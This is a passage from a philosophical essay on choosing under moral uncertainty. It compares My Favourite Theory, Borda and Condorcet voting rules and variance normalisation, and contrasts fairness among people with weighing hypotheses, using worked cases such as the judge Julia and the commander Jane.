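These drawbacks might be acceptable if the aim were to stop a small group from controlling everyone else. Szabo and colleagues describe fanaticism as allowing theories to act as dictators or oligarchs, and say it undermines the "democratic" motive for consulting several ethical perspectives. Their definition of credence fits this description because it measures how far a society supports a theory. If 99% of the people the robot serves are utilitarians and it ignores them, they can complain.

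They add that their results apply equally to a single agent who is uncertain about ethics. The theorems do, because they depend only on the numbers, but the democratic motive does not. If 0.99 is the probability that utilitarianism is correct, there is no majority for the robot to ignore. It faces a 99% chance that going right is 1 unit worse and a 1% chance that going left is 9,000 units worse. If those numbers are accurate, it should go right, just as it is sensible for people to insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

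One can still doubt the numbers' accuracy, since the robot needs a reason to put deontology's scores in the thousands and utilitarianism's in single digits. As Baker noted, doubts about relying on expected value when probabilities are far below 1% apply equally when the uncertainty is only about facts.

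## Voting and normalisation when hypotheses share no scale

When hypotheses only rank options, or use units that their content gives no way to compare, the agent can't calculate expected choiceworthiness. Many voting methods can choose a winner from ranked ballots without information about how strongly voters prefer one option to another, so MacAskill proposed treating each hypothesis as a voter whose vote is weighted by the agent's credence in it.

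### Following the most probable hypothesis

The simplest rule that needs no comparisons is Gracely's, which follows the most probable hypothesis. It is now usually called *My Favourite Theory*. A similar rule, *My Favourite Option*, selects the option most likely to be best.

MacAskill and colleagues test both rules on the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. A crowd outside wants a conviction. If she acquits him now, the crowd will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. Julia's three hypotheses only rank her options.

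| Hypothesis | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontology | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Julia convicts an innocent man under both rules, because her credence in utilitarianism is one percentage point higher than her credence in common-sense morality. Yet she is 65% confident that conviction is the worst option, and certain that a retrial is at least second best. This doesn't affect the result under either rule, because both use only the option that each theory ranks first.

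The *Borda rule*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. On each hypothesis, an option gets one point for every option below it. The agent multiplies these points by the hypothesis's credence and adds up the results. In percentage points of credence, the scores are:

- Convict: 35 × 2 = 70
- Retrial: 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134
- Acquit: 34 × 1 + 31 × 2 = 96

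So Julia should order a retrial, which seems right.

The more familiar complaint against My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose option X is worth 5 on a slightly more probable theory and 1 on its rival, while Y is worth 4 on both. The rule selects X, although compared with Y it seems to gain 1 unit on one theory and lose 3 on the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that this complaint compares units across theories, which the rule's defenders think we can't do. Julia's case is a better objection because it uses only rankings.

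Gustafsson, who defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, also responds to the problem that a theory can lose first place when it is split into versions. He would count two theories as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice where they prescribe different things. MacAskill's counterexample is an agent who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more they matter, so she splits her credence among many versions of the view. Each gets less credence than utilitarianism, so under the rule she should follow utilitarianism. Gustafsson replies that if these versions belong together, there must be a principled way to group them, and the rule can use it. If they don't, the low credence of each may be a fair penalty for its arbitrary details. But nobody has stated such a principle,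 and the penalty is hard to accept when the agent is almost certain that some version of prioritarianism is correct.

### Condorcet methods and changing credences

Voting theorists often prefer methods that compare options in pairs, an idea that comes from the Marquis de Condorcet. One option *beats* another if the agent thinks it is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. An option that beats all the others is a *Condorcet winner*, and a *Condorcet method* is any rule that selects such an option whenever there is one. In Julia's case, a retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31, so Condorcet methods select a retrial, as Borda's method does.

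Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In another of the book's cases, Jason, a sales manager, must choose between three applicants. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in a view based on qualifications that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The *Simpson–Kramer method* resolves such cycles by selecting the option whose largest defeat is smallest. Here it selects C, who loses only to B, by 60 to 40.

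Borda also selects C, with 110 points against 100 for A and 90 for B. Now suppose the percentages are groups of voters. The first group ranks C last. If its members falsely report the ranking B, A, C, the scores become 70 for A, 120 for B and 110 for C, so B, their second choice, wins. Borda is notorious for rewarding this kind of strategic voting. Condorcet methods are more resistant to it, which is a serious reason to prefer them for elections.

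Strategic voting does not matter for hypotheses. The agent knows how each hypothesis ranks her options, and she would deceive only herself if she pretended that the virtue theory ranked B first.

A different consideration becomes more important. The size of an electorate rarely changes during a count, but an agent's credences change whenever she learns something relevant. MacAskill and colleagues therefore require *Updating Consistency*:

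Suppose X is better than Y on some hypothesis, and the rule ranks X above Y. If the agent then raises her credence in that hypothesis and lowers her other credences in proportion, the rule must still rank X above Y.

The voting counterpart is that an extra voter with the same preferences as an existing one should not get a worse result by voting. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that Condorcet methods violate this condition.

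The book illustrates the violation with Jane, a military commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), travel moderately armed (C) or travel very heavily armed (D). In A, ten enemy civilians die and all the soldiers survive. In B, ten enemy engineers die, along with a tenth of the soldiers on each side. In C, a quarter of the soldiers on each side die. In D, 5 of Jane's 100 soldiers die, as do all 100 enemy soldiers. She is uncertain between five views, and then hears new arguments for the fifth.

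| Hypothesis | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| T2, partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| T3, mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| T4, moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| T5, thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The margin in each pair is the credence on one side minus the credence on the other.

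| Pair | Before, in sixteenths | After, in twentieths |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins by 6 | A wins by 2 |
| A and C | A wins by 6 | A wins by 2 |
| A and D | D wins by 6 | D wins by 10 |
| B and C | B wins by 8 | B wins by 4 |
| B and D | B wins by 2 | D wins by 2 |
| C and D | C wins by 4 | C wins by 8 |

Before the update, the largest defeats of A, B, C and D are 6, 6, 8 and 4, so the Simpson–Kramer method selects D. Afterwards they are 10, 2, 4 and 8, so it selects B. Jane has become more confident in T5, on which D is better than B, and the rule has moved from D to B. It does so even though D now beats B directly, because T5 ranks C first and its extra credence makes D's defeat by C much larger. (A footnote in the book says that C loses by 5 twentieths and that D's largest defeat is to B, but these slips don't affect the winner.)

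Updating Consistency is, if anything, easier to defend for hypotheses than for voters. A voter in T5's place could complain that voting had harmed her, which a hypothesis can't do. But evidence for T5 is evidence that D is better than B, and it makes the rule switch from D to B.

The Borda rule satisfies the condition, since raising the credence in a hypothesis always adds more points to the options it ranks higher. Jane's Borda scores start at 27 for A, 26 for B, 24 for D and 19 for C. After the update they are 32 for D, 31 for C, 30 for B and 27 for A, which is close to T5's own ranking. (The book has B ahead of C because its calculation gives T5 a weight of 4 instead of 5.)

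My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option also satisfy Updating Consistency, so the condition does not single out Borda. MacAskill and colleagues reject those rules because of cases like Julia's, and add a condition called *Cancellation*. It requires all options to be equally appropriate if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that, among rules that award points for positions in a ranking, only Borda satisfies the corresponding condition for voters.

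Cancellation is open to doubt. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. Cancellation ranks all three options equally, but she might prefer B because neither ranking puts it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference resembles risk aversion, and that an agent who is risk-neutral about choiceworthiness should also be risk-neutral about ranks. They assume that falling from first to second matters exactly as much as falling from second to third.

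### Ranks, menus and duplicate options

A central objection in Tarsney's 2019 response to MacAskill is that the Borda rule, by giving equal steps to adjacent ranks, treats an ordinal hypothesis as if it contained information about gaps. The four options from the earlier table show that changing the steps can change the winner. If we keep only the order of the scores, H1 ranks the options A, C, D, B and H2 ranks them B, C, D, A. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, A has 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and C has 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.0, so A wins. If second place were worth 2.2 points instead of 2, C would win with 2.2. Neither hypothesis contains anything that favours one set of points over the other.

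One can defend equal steps between ranks as a rough estimate of how strongly voters prefer one option to another, which their ballots did not record. But if Kant's ethics is merely ordinal, it has no such strengths of preference to estimate.

The result also depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent gets a fifth option, E, worth 5.5 on both hypotheses. E is worse than C on both, so she should never choose it. But adding E gives C an extra point on both hypotheses and A an extra point only on H1. A now has 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points and C has 3.0, so C wins. Removing an option can have a similar effect. If applicant A withdraws, Jason should hire B instead of C, since there is a 60% probability that B is better.

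Some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose that, for fixed credences, a rule uses only the hypotheses' rankings of the available options, always produces a complete and transitive ranking, and ranks one option above another whenever every hypothesis does. Suppose also that adding or removing other options never changes how it ranks a pair. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 then implies that, with three or more options, there must be one hypothesis whose strict preferences always prevail. In a society, the equivalent would be a dictator, which is why economists find the theorem troubling. My Favourite Theory has exactly this form, but applying it to one agent's hypotheses oppresses no one. The reason to reject it must be that less probable hypotheses still provide evidence about what is best, as they do in Julia's case.

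The Borda rule is also sensitive to how we count options. In a case the book credits to Graham Oddie, Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing (A), flip a switch to divert the train so that it kills one person (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks B, C, A. She has 30% in a simple Kantian view, which ranks A first and ties the others, and 30% in a more sophisticated one, which ranks A, B, C. To deal with ties, the book scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. B then has 50 points, A has 40 and C has −90. But suppose Sophie can push the switch left or right, with the same effect, and we count these as two options. A then has 60 points and each way of diverting the train has 50, so under the Borda rule she should do nothing and let the five people die.

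MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, called its *measure*, so that the sizes add up to 1. An option's score is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If A, B and C each have size 1/3, and we split B into two options of size 1/6, diverting the train scores about 16.7 both before and after the split, and A scores about 13.3.

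Tarsney's second objection in 2019 was that any natural measure may make the answer depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. Gustafsson raises the related problem of duplicate options. Splitting an option leaves the total size unchanged, but Sophie might gain a real duplicate, such as a second switch that does the same thing. This would increase the size of the options that divert the train, which can change the result. In elections, parties could exploit this by nominating extra candidates. No one is manipulating Sophie's options, but duplicates can still change her result because the problem comes from the set of options, which both kinds of aggregation have.

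Tarsney proposed a Condorcet method instead, the *uncovered set*. If there are no ties, one option *covers* another when it beats that option and everything that option beats. The rule permits every option that no other option covers. A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so Julia has to order a retrial. Adding option E to the earlier table makes no difference, because A still beats every other option.

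Tarsney argued that the rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods, and it does well in Jane's case. Before the update, B covers C and the rule permits A, B and D. Afterwards, A covers B and the rule permits A, C and D. The new evidence for T5 replaces B with C, which is best on T5. However, the rule leaves Jane with three options out of four, and in Jason's case it permits all three applicants. It also follows any hypothesis with a credence above one half, because that hypothesis decides every pairwise comparison by itself, so an agent 51% confident in one ranking would ignore the other 49%.

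### Giving hypotheses equal say

Many hypotheses contain more than a ranking even though they share no unit. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 on one hypothesis and 0, 90 and 100 on another, and the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of one half. All three options tie under the Borda rule, although B is close to the best on both.

Lockhart's *Principle of Equity among Moral Theories* uses this extra information. It gives the best available option the same value under every hypothesis, and does likewise for the worst. The second hypothesis then becomes 0, 9 and 10, and the expectations are 5 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. Lockhart compared this to democratic principles that count everyone's vote equally, however strong their preferences are. The nearest voting system is range voting, in which people score every candidate between fixed limits, such as 0 and 10.

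In 2013, Sepielli criticised Lockhart's principle, asking why we should equalise the best and worst scores rather than the best score and the average, for example. He also argued that rescaling within each decision makes it impossible for a choice to matter more on one hypothesis than on another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kant's ethics, but the principle makes the stakes equal. The relative size of the gap between the same two options can also change from one decision to another when the best or worst option is different.

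A further objection is that fairness applies to people, not theories. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* puts it, "one cannot be unfair to a theory" just because it loses out in the calculation. If a hypothesis implies that little is at stake, the agent should represent it that way.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that a hypothesis with higher stakes should have more influence where comparisons exist. But if there is no fact about how two hypotheses compare, neither has higher stakes, so giving them equal influence doesn't misrepresent either. They want a scale that favours neither hypothesis, and they illustrate the danger of other choices with total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. Suppose the agent assumes that the two views agree about differences in value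 in a world with one person. In a world of 8 billion, an extra unit of welfare for one person is then worth 1 on the total view and one eight-billionth on the average view, so the total view determines almost every decision about population. If she instead assumes that they agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every such decision.

This answers the charge of misrepresentation, but it doesn't yet show that equal influence is the right aim. If no fact connects the units, a scale that favours the total view doesn't misrepresent anything either. The article gives a better reason to care about influence. When an agent is very confident in a hypothesis, whatever its content, the method should not generally recommend options that are very bad on that hypothesis. This reason doesn't assume that we owe hypotheses anything.

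The article calls the aim *equal say* and argues that Lockhart's principle does not achieve it. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which every lie is as wrong as anything can be, and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If she equates the two views' best possible options with each other, and likewise their worst, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one. It would then be wrong for her to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist view were only 0.000001%.

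The absolutist view gains this influence because it puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other. *Variance normalisation* corrects for this. For a hypothesis that gives n options the scores v₁ to vₙ, with an average of m, the variance is

((v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²) / n.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The agent divides each hypothesis's scores by their standard deviation, then chooses the option with the highest expected rescaled score. A hypothesis on which every option is equally good needs no rescaling. In the following example, she has a credence of 0.4 in H1 and 0.6 in H2.

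| Option | H1 | H2 | Expectation after equalising ranges | Expectation after equalising variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 5 | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| X | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Z | 0 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The ranges are equal, so Lockhart's principle does not change the relative scale, and W wins. But the standard deviation is 5 on H1 and about 3.54 on H2, where two of the options lie in the middle of the range. Equalising the variances therefore increases the relative weight of H2 by about 41%, and Y wins.

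Sepielli's suggestion of equalising the distance between the best score and the average does worse. Suppose one hypothesis gives four options the scores 10, 10, 10 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0, 0 and 10. These are mirror images, so neither should have more influence. But the best score is 2.5 above the average on the first and 7.5 above it on the second, so equalising these distances would give the first hypothesis three times the influence of the second. Equalising ranges or variances would give them equal influence.

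There are also two formal arguments for normalising by variance. The first represents each hypothesis as a point in space whose coordinates are the scores it gives the options. A hypothesis that scores all options equally has no influence on any decision, so we can measure a hypothesis's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. If the scores for A and B are −4 and 1, the nearest such point is (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54. If the scores are 3 and 4, the distance is only about 0.71. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so hypotheses with equal distances have equal variances.

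The argument relies on measuring distance in the ordinary way, along a straight line. The article shows that if we measure it by the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal say requires equal ranges, as Lockhart thought. If we add up the differences in all the coordinates, equal say requires equal average distances from the median.

The second argument adapts voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election. The agent imagines not knowing how her credence will be divided, and asks how much a tiny increase in her credence in one hypothesis would improve her choice by that hypothesis's own standards. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement the same for all hypotheses. If she counts only the chance of changing the decision, not how much better the new choice is, equal influence instead requires equalising the average gap between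 two options. The article favours variance normalisation because it is the only method that both arguments can support. But each argument assumes that equal influence is the goal and depends on a choice between several ways to measure influence.

Normalising hypotheses also requires deciding which options to include. *Narrow* methods use only the options available in the current decision, while *broad* methods use all the options the agent might ever face. With two options, any narrow method makes the gap between them the same size on every hypothesis, so it picks the option that is more likely to be better. If Jason considers the applicants in pairs, he hires A over B, B over C, and C over A. The article rejects narrow methods partly because of such cycles and partly because they don't let a decision have higher stakes on one hypothesis than on another.

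In their 2020 book, MacAskill, Ord and Bykvist tentatively reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that no one could use a broad method, because no one knows where an option falls in the distribution of all possible options. In the article, MacAskill, Ord and Cotton-Barratt concede this but reply that they are describing which choices are correct, and that the procedure for making those choices may be different.

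### Mixing rankings and scores

An election designer can give every voter the same kind of ballot, but an agent can't choose whether a hypothesis provides scores or only a ranking, and she may have some credence in hypotheses of both kinds.

One natural approach is to first combine the hypotheses that share a scale, then combine the result with other interval-scale hypotheses by equalising variances, and finally add the ordinal hypotheses with the Borda rule. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can violate Updating Consistency. In their example, T1 has a credence of 4/9 and only ranks the options A, B, C. T2 and T3 have credences of 2/9 and 3/9 and share a scale. The options are worth 20, 10 and 0 on T2, and 0, 10 and 20 on T3.

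Combining T2 and T3 first produces the ranking C, B, A with a weight of 5/9, which outweighs T1, so C wins. But if the agent's credence in T2 falls to zero and the others rise in proportion, T1 has 4/7 and T3 has 3/7, so A wins. A gains when the agent rejects T2, even though T2 ranks A first, because the first stage discards T2's support for A before comparing the result with T1.

They tentatively prefer to aggregate everything in one step. The agent treats T1's Borda scores as if they were values, rescales them so that their variance matches that of the scores on the scale T2 and T3 share, and takes one expectation. T1's scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 20, 10 and 0. The expectations are then about 13.3 for A, 10 for B and 6.7 for C, so A wins. It also wins without T2.

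Tarsney pointed out privately to MacAskill and colleagues that the same violation can return if the facts are uncertain. Suppose a single hypothesis replaces T2 and T3, and its values are 20, 10 and 0 in one state of the world and 0, 10 and 20 in another. If the agent takes that hypothesis's expectation over the states before rescaling it, she again discards its support for A. MacAskill and colleagues suggest taking one expectation over facts and hypotheses together. They accept that this method ignores any attitude to risk that a hypothesis includes, such as always avoiding the worst outcome.

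In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney argues that hypotheses can vary much more than the contrast between rankings and scores suggests. An extreme libertarian view might only divide options into permitted and forbidden. Other views assign infinite values, or use a second kind of value only to break ties in the first. Common-sense morality may compare numbers of lives precisely but beauty only roughly. Tarsney considers adding structure to the simpler hypotheses, removing it from the richer ones, and combining all the hypotheses in stages. He finds serious drawbacks in all three approaches, but tentatively defends the last as the least bad.

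### Choices that every hypothesis ranks lower

Gustafsson's main argument applies to all the narrow methods in this section, including the one he used to defend. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. After she reads it, her credence in the theory it supports will be 0.6. She will then choose between going up and going down, and the values of these options depend on what she has learned.

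| The paper supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

If the paper supports T1, going up is best on the more probable theory, so My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option select it. Borda, Lockhart's principle and variance normalisation also select it, because with only two options their results don't depend on the gap being 3 on T2 and 1 on T1. If the paper supports T2, all five methods still select going up, for the same reason.

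She can evaluate the whole plan before she reads the paper. If T1 is correct, the probability that the paper supports T1 is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6. Going up in both cases then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1 and, by symmetry, 3.4 on T2. Going down in both cases has an expected value of 4 on each theory. Someone who uses any of these rules therefore follows a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories. Each comparison of 3.4 with 4 is within one theory, so the argument doesn't depend on a common unit. More generally, if her credence in the supported theory rises to 0.5 + ε, going up in both cases is worth 3 + 4ε, which is below 4 whenever ε is less than 1/4.

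The choice she faces depends on which theory the paper supports, which may seem odd, so Gustafsson constructs a longer case in which a separate chance event determines the options. With a credence of 0.6 after the update, the rules lead to a plan worth 5.3 on both theories, although another plan is worth 6 on both.

She might try to avoid the problem by comparing complete plans at the start and sticking to the best one. If she applies the Borda rule to the four plans, the plan of going down in both cases wins. But her later choice then depends on options she can no longer reach, and Gustafsson sees no reason to privilege the starting point in this way. If she applied My Favourite Theory in the same way, she would have to ignore what she learned from the paper.

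Even an arbitrary exchange rate between the theories avoids the problem, as long as it is fixed. Suppose she treats a unit on T2 as worth 0.2 units on T1. If the paper supports T1, going up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 3.08 and going down is worth 2.72, so she goes up. If it supports T2, going up is worth 1.0 and going down is worth 2.08, so she goes down. On T1, this plan is worth 4.6, which is better than going down in both cases. She may have chosen the wrong rate, but she doesn't follow a plan that is worse on both theories.

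Broad variance normalisation also fixes the rate across decisions, so the argument does not apply to it, but Gustafsson doubts that it works. Under total utilitarianism, options can be arbitrarily good, so the variance over all possible options may not exist without a measure that gives extreme options little weight. The article proposes using the agent's original credences about which options she would face, before she had any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on those credences. His argument is therefore stronger against the narrow methods that the 2020 book prefers than against the broad ones.

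He concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness with arbitrary comparisons might still be the best approach available. The only alternative he leaves open is that rationality requires being certain of one theory, which he says isn't much help to someone who is uncertain.

Majority voting can produce the same pattern among people. Suppose five groups of equal size vote on many proposals. Three groups support each proposal and two oppose it, with shifting alliances that put every group in the majority 60% of the time. Each proposal raises the majority's utility from 4 to 5 and lowers the minority's from 4 to 1. Each group can expect 3.4 under majority rule and 4 if nothing ever passes. The groups might still keep majority rule because it gives each member an equal say in every decision, which they may think they owe one another. The agent doesn't owe T1 and T2 an equal say, so she has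 no comparable reason to accept the loss.

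## Fairness, priority and claims: what people have and hypotheses lack

Members of a society may owe one another an equal say because they are separate people, each with a life of their own. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) famously objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He also explains why the utilitarian sum can seem so natural. A person may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a society, accepting losses to some members for larger gains to others. Utilitarians have imagined an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were her own, weighs them by their intensity and satisfies them as far as possible, much as a consumer decides what to buy. But if Ann gets 10 and Ben gets nothing, nobody has accepted a loss in exchange for a larger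 gain of their own.

Rawls argues from the premise that the right principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing. Societies consist of distinct people with separate aims, so he thinks we shouldn't expect the right principles for them to be utilitarian, though he admits that separate people might still agree on a utilitarian principle. By the same premise, a rule for a society can be wrong for one agent with several hypotheses, just as a rule for one person can be wrong for a society. A rule designed for people might still suit hypotheses, but the reason couldn't be that people are separate.

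An uncertain agent is more like someone who gambles on her own behalf than like Rawls's prudent individual. Someone who goes to the dentist today has healthier teeth next month, so the same person bears the discomfort and gets the benefit. But if the agent chooses A and H2 is correct, her choice is worth 0, and no later gain of 10 makes up for it.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) show in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* how much it matters who bears a risk. In the following version of their example, the two states are equally likely, and the highest figure, 90, is arbitrary.

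| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble | Chelsey 60, Dave 60 | Chelsey 60, Dave 60 |
| Gamble for Chelsey's sake | Chelsey 40, Dave 60 | Chelsey 90, Dave 60 |
| Gamble for Dave's sake | Chelsey 40, Dave 60 | Chelsey 60, Dave 90 |

Both gambles lead to well-being levels of 40 and 60 in one state and 60 and 90 in the other. But the first raises Chelsey's expected well-being from 60 to 65, so whoever chose it could tell her afterwards that it was the best choice for her, given what they knew. The second lowers her expected well-being to 50 for Dave's benefit. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that, for some sizes of the prize, only the first is permissible. An agent whose hypotheses concern her own good can give herself the same justification for choosing A.

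### A coin toss between A and B

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should hold a lottery. Giving the kidney to Ann would be as good as giving it to Ben, but it seems better if the one who goes without had a fair chance. Diamond (1967) used a case of this kind against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) present the conflict as a table in *Fairness and risk attitudes*.

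| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Ben gets the kidney |
| Don't toss | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

The two options have the same outcome if the coin lands heads and equally good outcomes if it lands tails. A principle like statewise dominance then implies that the options are equally good, so anyone who thinks the toss is better must either reject the principle or describe the outcomes differently.

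The philosopher John Broome's 1990 article "Fairness" gives an account of why the lottery matters. Some reasons for giving a person something are claims, which means that we owe it to that person. Fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, and when we can't divide a good, an equal chance is the nearest substitute. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey add that someone who cared only about Ann, such as a guardian, would regard a half chance of the kidney as equivalent to half its value for certain. The toss therefore advances both patients' interests equally at the time of the decision. They think this reduces the unfairness of the result without removing it. (Some philosophers, including David Wasserman, deny that inequalities in chances affect fairness at all.)

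The official choosing between A and B for Ann and Ben is in the same position as the hospital. Each option gives one person 10 and the other 0, while a coin toss between them gives each person an expected 5. If the columns are instead hypotheses, each with a credence of one half, the agent gains nothing by tossing a coin, because A, B and the toss all have an expected value of 5 and are equally risky.

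Bradley and Stefánsson relate the case for the lottery to people's attitude to risk and the planner's attitude to inequality. Suppose Ann and Ben each consider a half chance of 10 units as good as 4 for certain, and the official considers 10 for one of them and 0 for the other only as good as 3 each. If he evaluates options by what people's prospects are worth to them, the toss is as good as 4 each, so it is better than giving one of them the 10. If a half chance were worth only 2 to them, the toss would be worse. For a single agent, A and the toss are both a half chance of 10, so they must be as good as the same sure amount.

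Broome answers Diamond by including the fairness of the toss in the description of the outcomes, as Riedener does for hypotheses on which fair chances have value. This removes the conflict with dominance, but an agent can use the method only if the procedure has value on at least one of her hypotheses. If tossing a coin first doesn't change A's value on either H1 or H2, redescribing A to include the toss makes no difference.

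### Priority for people and caution for hypotheses

A and D both have a utilitarian sum of 10, but A gives everything to Ann, while D gives Ann and Ben 5 each. Prioritarians prefer D because it benefits Ben, who would have nothing under A. If we represent their view by adding up the square roots of each person's utility, A scores √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16 and D scores 2√5 ≈ 4.47. C scores 2√6 ≈ 4.90 and is still the best.

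Another explanation is the *Competing Claims View*, which *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2012) describes as an alternative to the idea that inequality is bad in itself. As *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off* summarises it, a person has a claim to a benefit when her well-being is at stake, and the claim is stronger the more she can expect to gain and the worse off she is compared with others. In the choice between A and D, Ann and Ben each have 5 units at stake, but Ben's claim is stronger because A would leave him worse off than Ann. In the choice between A and C, he also has more at stake, since C would give him 6 units more than A and Ann only 4 fewer. If the official chooses A, Ben can complain that he went without so that Ann, who would have been well off anyway, could have more.

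An agent with a credence of one half in each hypothesis may also prefer D to A. But H2 is not worse off than H1, so the only plausible reason left is caution, as Riedener argued about a similar choice.

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, from 2013, shows what such caution could look like. For an option with two possible values, the agent starts with the lower value and adds the difference between them, multiplied by a function r of the probability p of getting the higher one:

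lower value + r(p) × (higher value − lower value).

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expectation. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which reduces the weight of uncertain improvements. With credences of 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, A then scores 0 + 0.49 × 10 = 4.9.

| Option | Expectation | Risk-weighted expectation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4.9 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

C is now the best option, as it is for Ann and Ben, and even D is slightly better than A. Someone who saw only the final choice might think the agent had been fair to H2.

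Unlike priority, however, caution depends on the probabilities. Under this rule, A ranks above C when 10p² is greater than 6, which means the agent's credence in H1 is above about 0.77. If she learned that H1 was correct, she would have no reason left to choose C. But even if the official knows everything about Ann and Ben, he still has a reason to avoid leaving Ben with nothing.

The two reasons can support opposite choices, as in another of Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's examples. One option is a coin toss that gives 80 to either Gina or Herb and 40 to the other. The alternative gives Gina 79 and Herb 41 for certain. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey prefer the toss in a case like this, because the certain option hardly improves the worse-off person's result and gives Herb much worse prospects than Gina. They would prefer the certain option if its two amounts were close enough together.

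Suppose instead that these are values on two hypotheses, each with a credence of one half. The toss and the certain option both have an expectation of 60. A cautious agent who squares the probabilities of the final results scores the toss at 40 + 0.25 × 40 = 50 and the certain option at 41 + 0.25 × 38 = 50.5, and so chooses the option that seemed unfair to Herb. An agent who is neutral about risk is indifferent. Neither agent has a reason to prefer the toss.

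An explicitly egalitarian rule also loses its egalitarian effect when we apply it to hypotheses. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's preferred rule uses the *equally distributed equivalent*. If Arnaldur has 40 and Bea has 80, and this is only as good as 50 for each of them, then 50 is the equivalent. When there is risk, the rule finds the equivalent of each possible outcome and then takes the expectation. For Ann and Ben, A is certain to produce 10 and 0, and its equivalent might be 3. For the agent, A has only one value in each possibility, so there is no inequality to correct for and the rule gives the ordinary expectation of 7. (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey apply their rule to a mixture of final and expected well-being, but this makes no difference here.)

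It is also debatable whether the agent should be cautious at all. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think caution about money is sensible, because extra money does less for someone who already has more. They argue that well-being is different, at least if we measure it by how a fully rational person would choose among gambles in her own interest. Each unit of well-being is then worth the same to her, so someone acting for her sake has no reason to turn down a gamble with higher expected well-being.

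The same argument, applied to choiceworthiness, doesn't settle how to gamble between H1 and H2, because each hypothesis's scores reflect only how gambles compare if that hypothesis is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory by itself permits an agent to be averse to risk in choiceworthiness. Buchak's rule goes beyond that theory, because it violates the independence axiom that Riedener's theorem uses. Caution may therefore be a good reason to choose C over A, but an agent who chooses A isn't being unfair to anyone.

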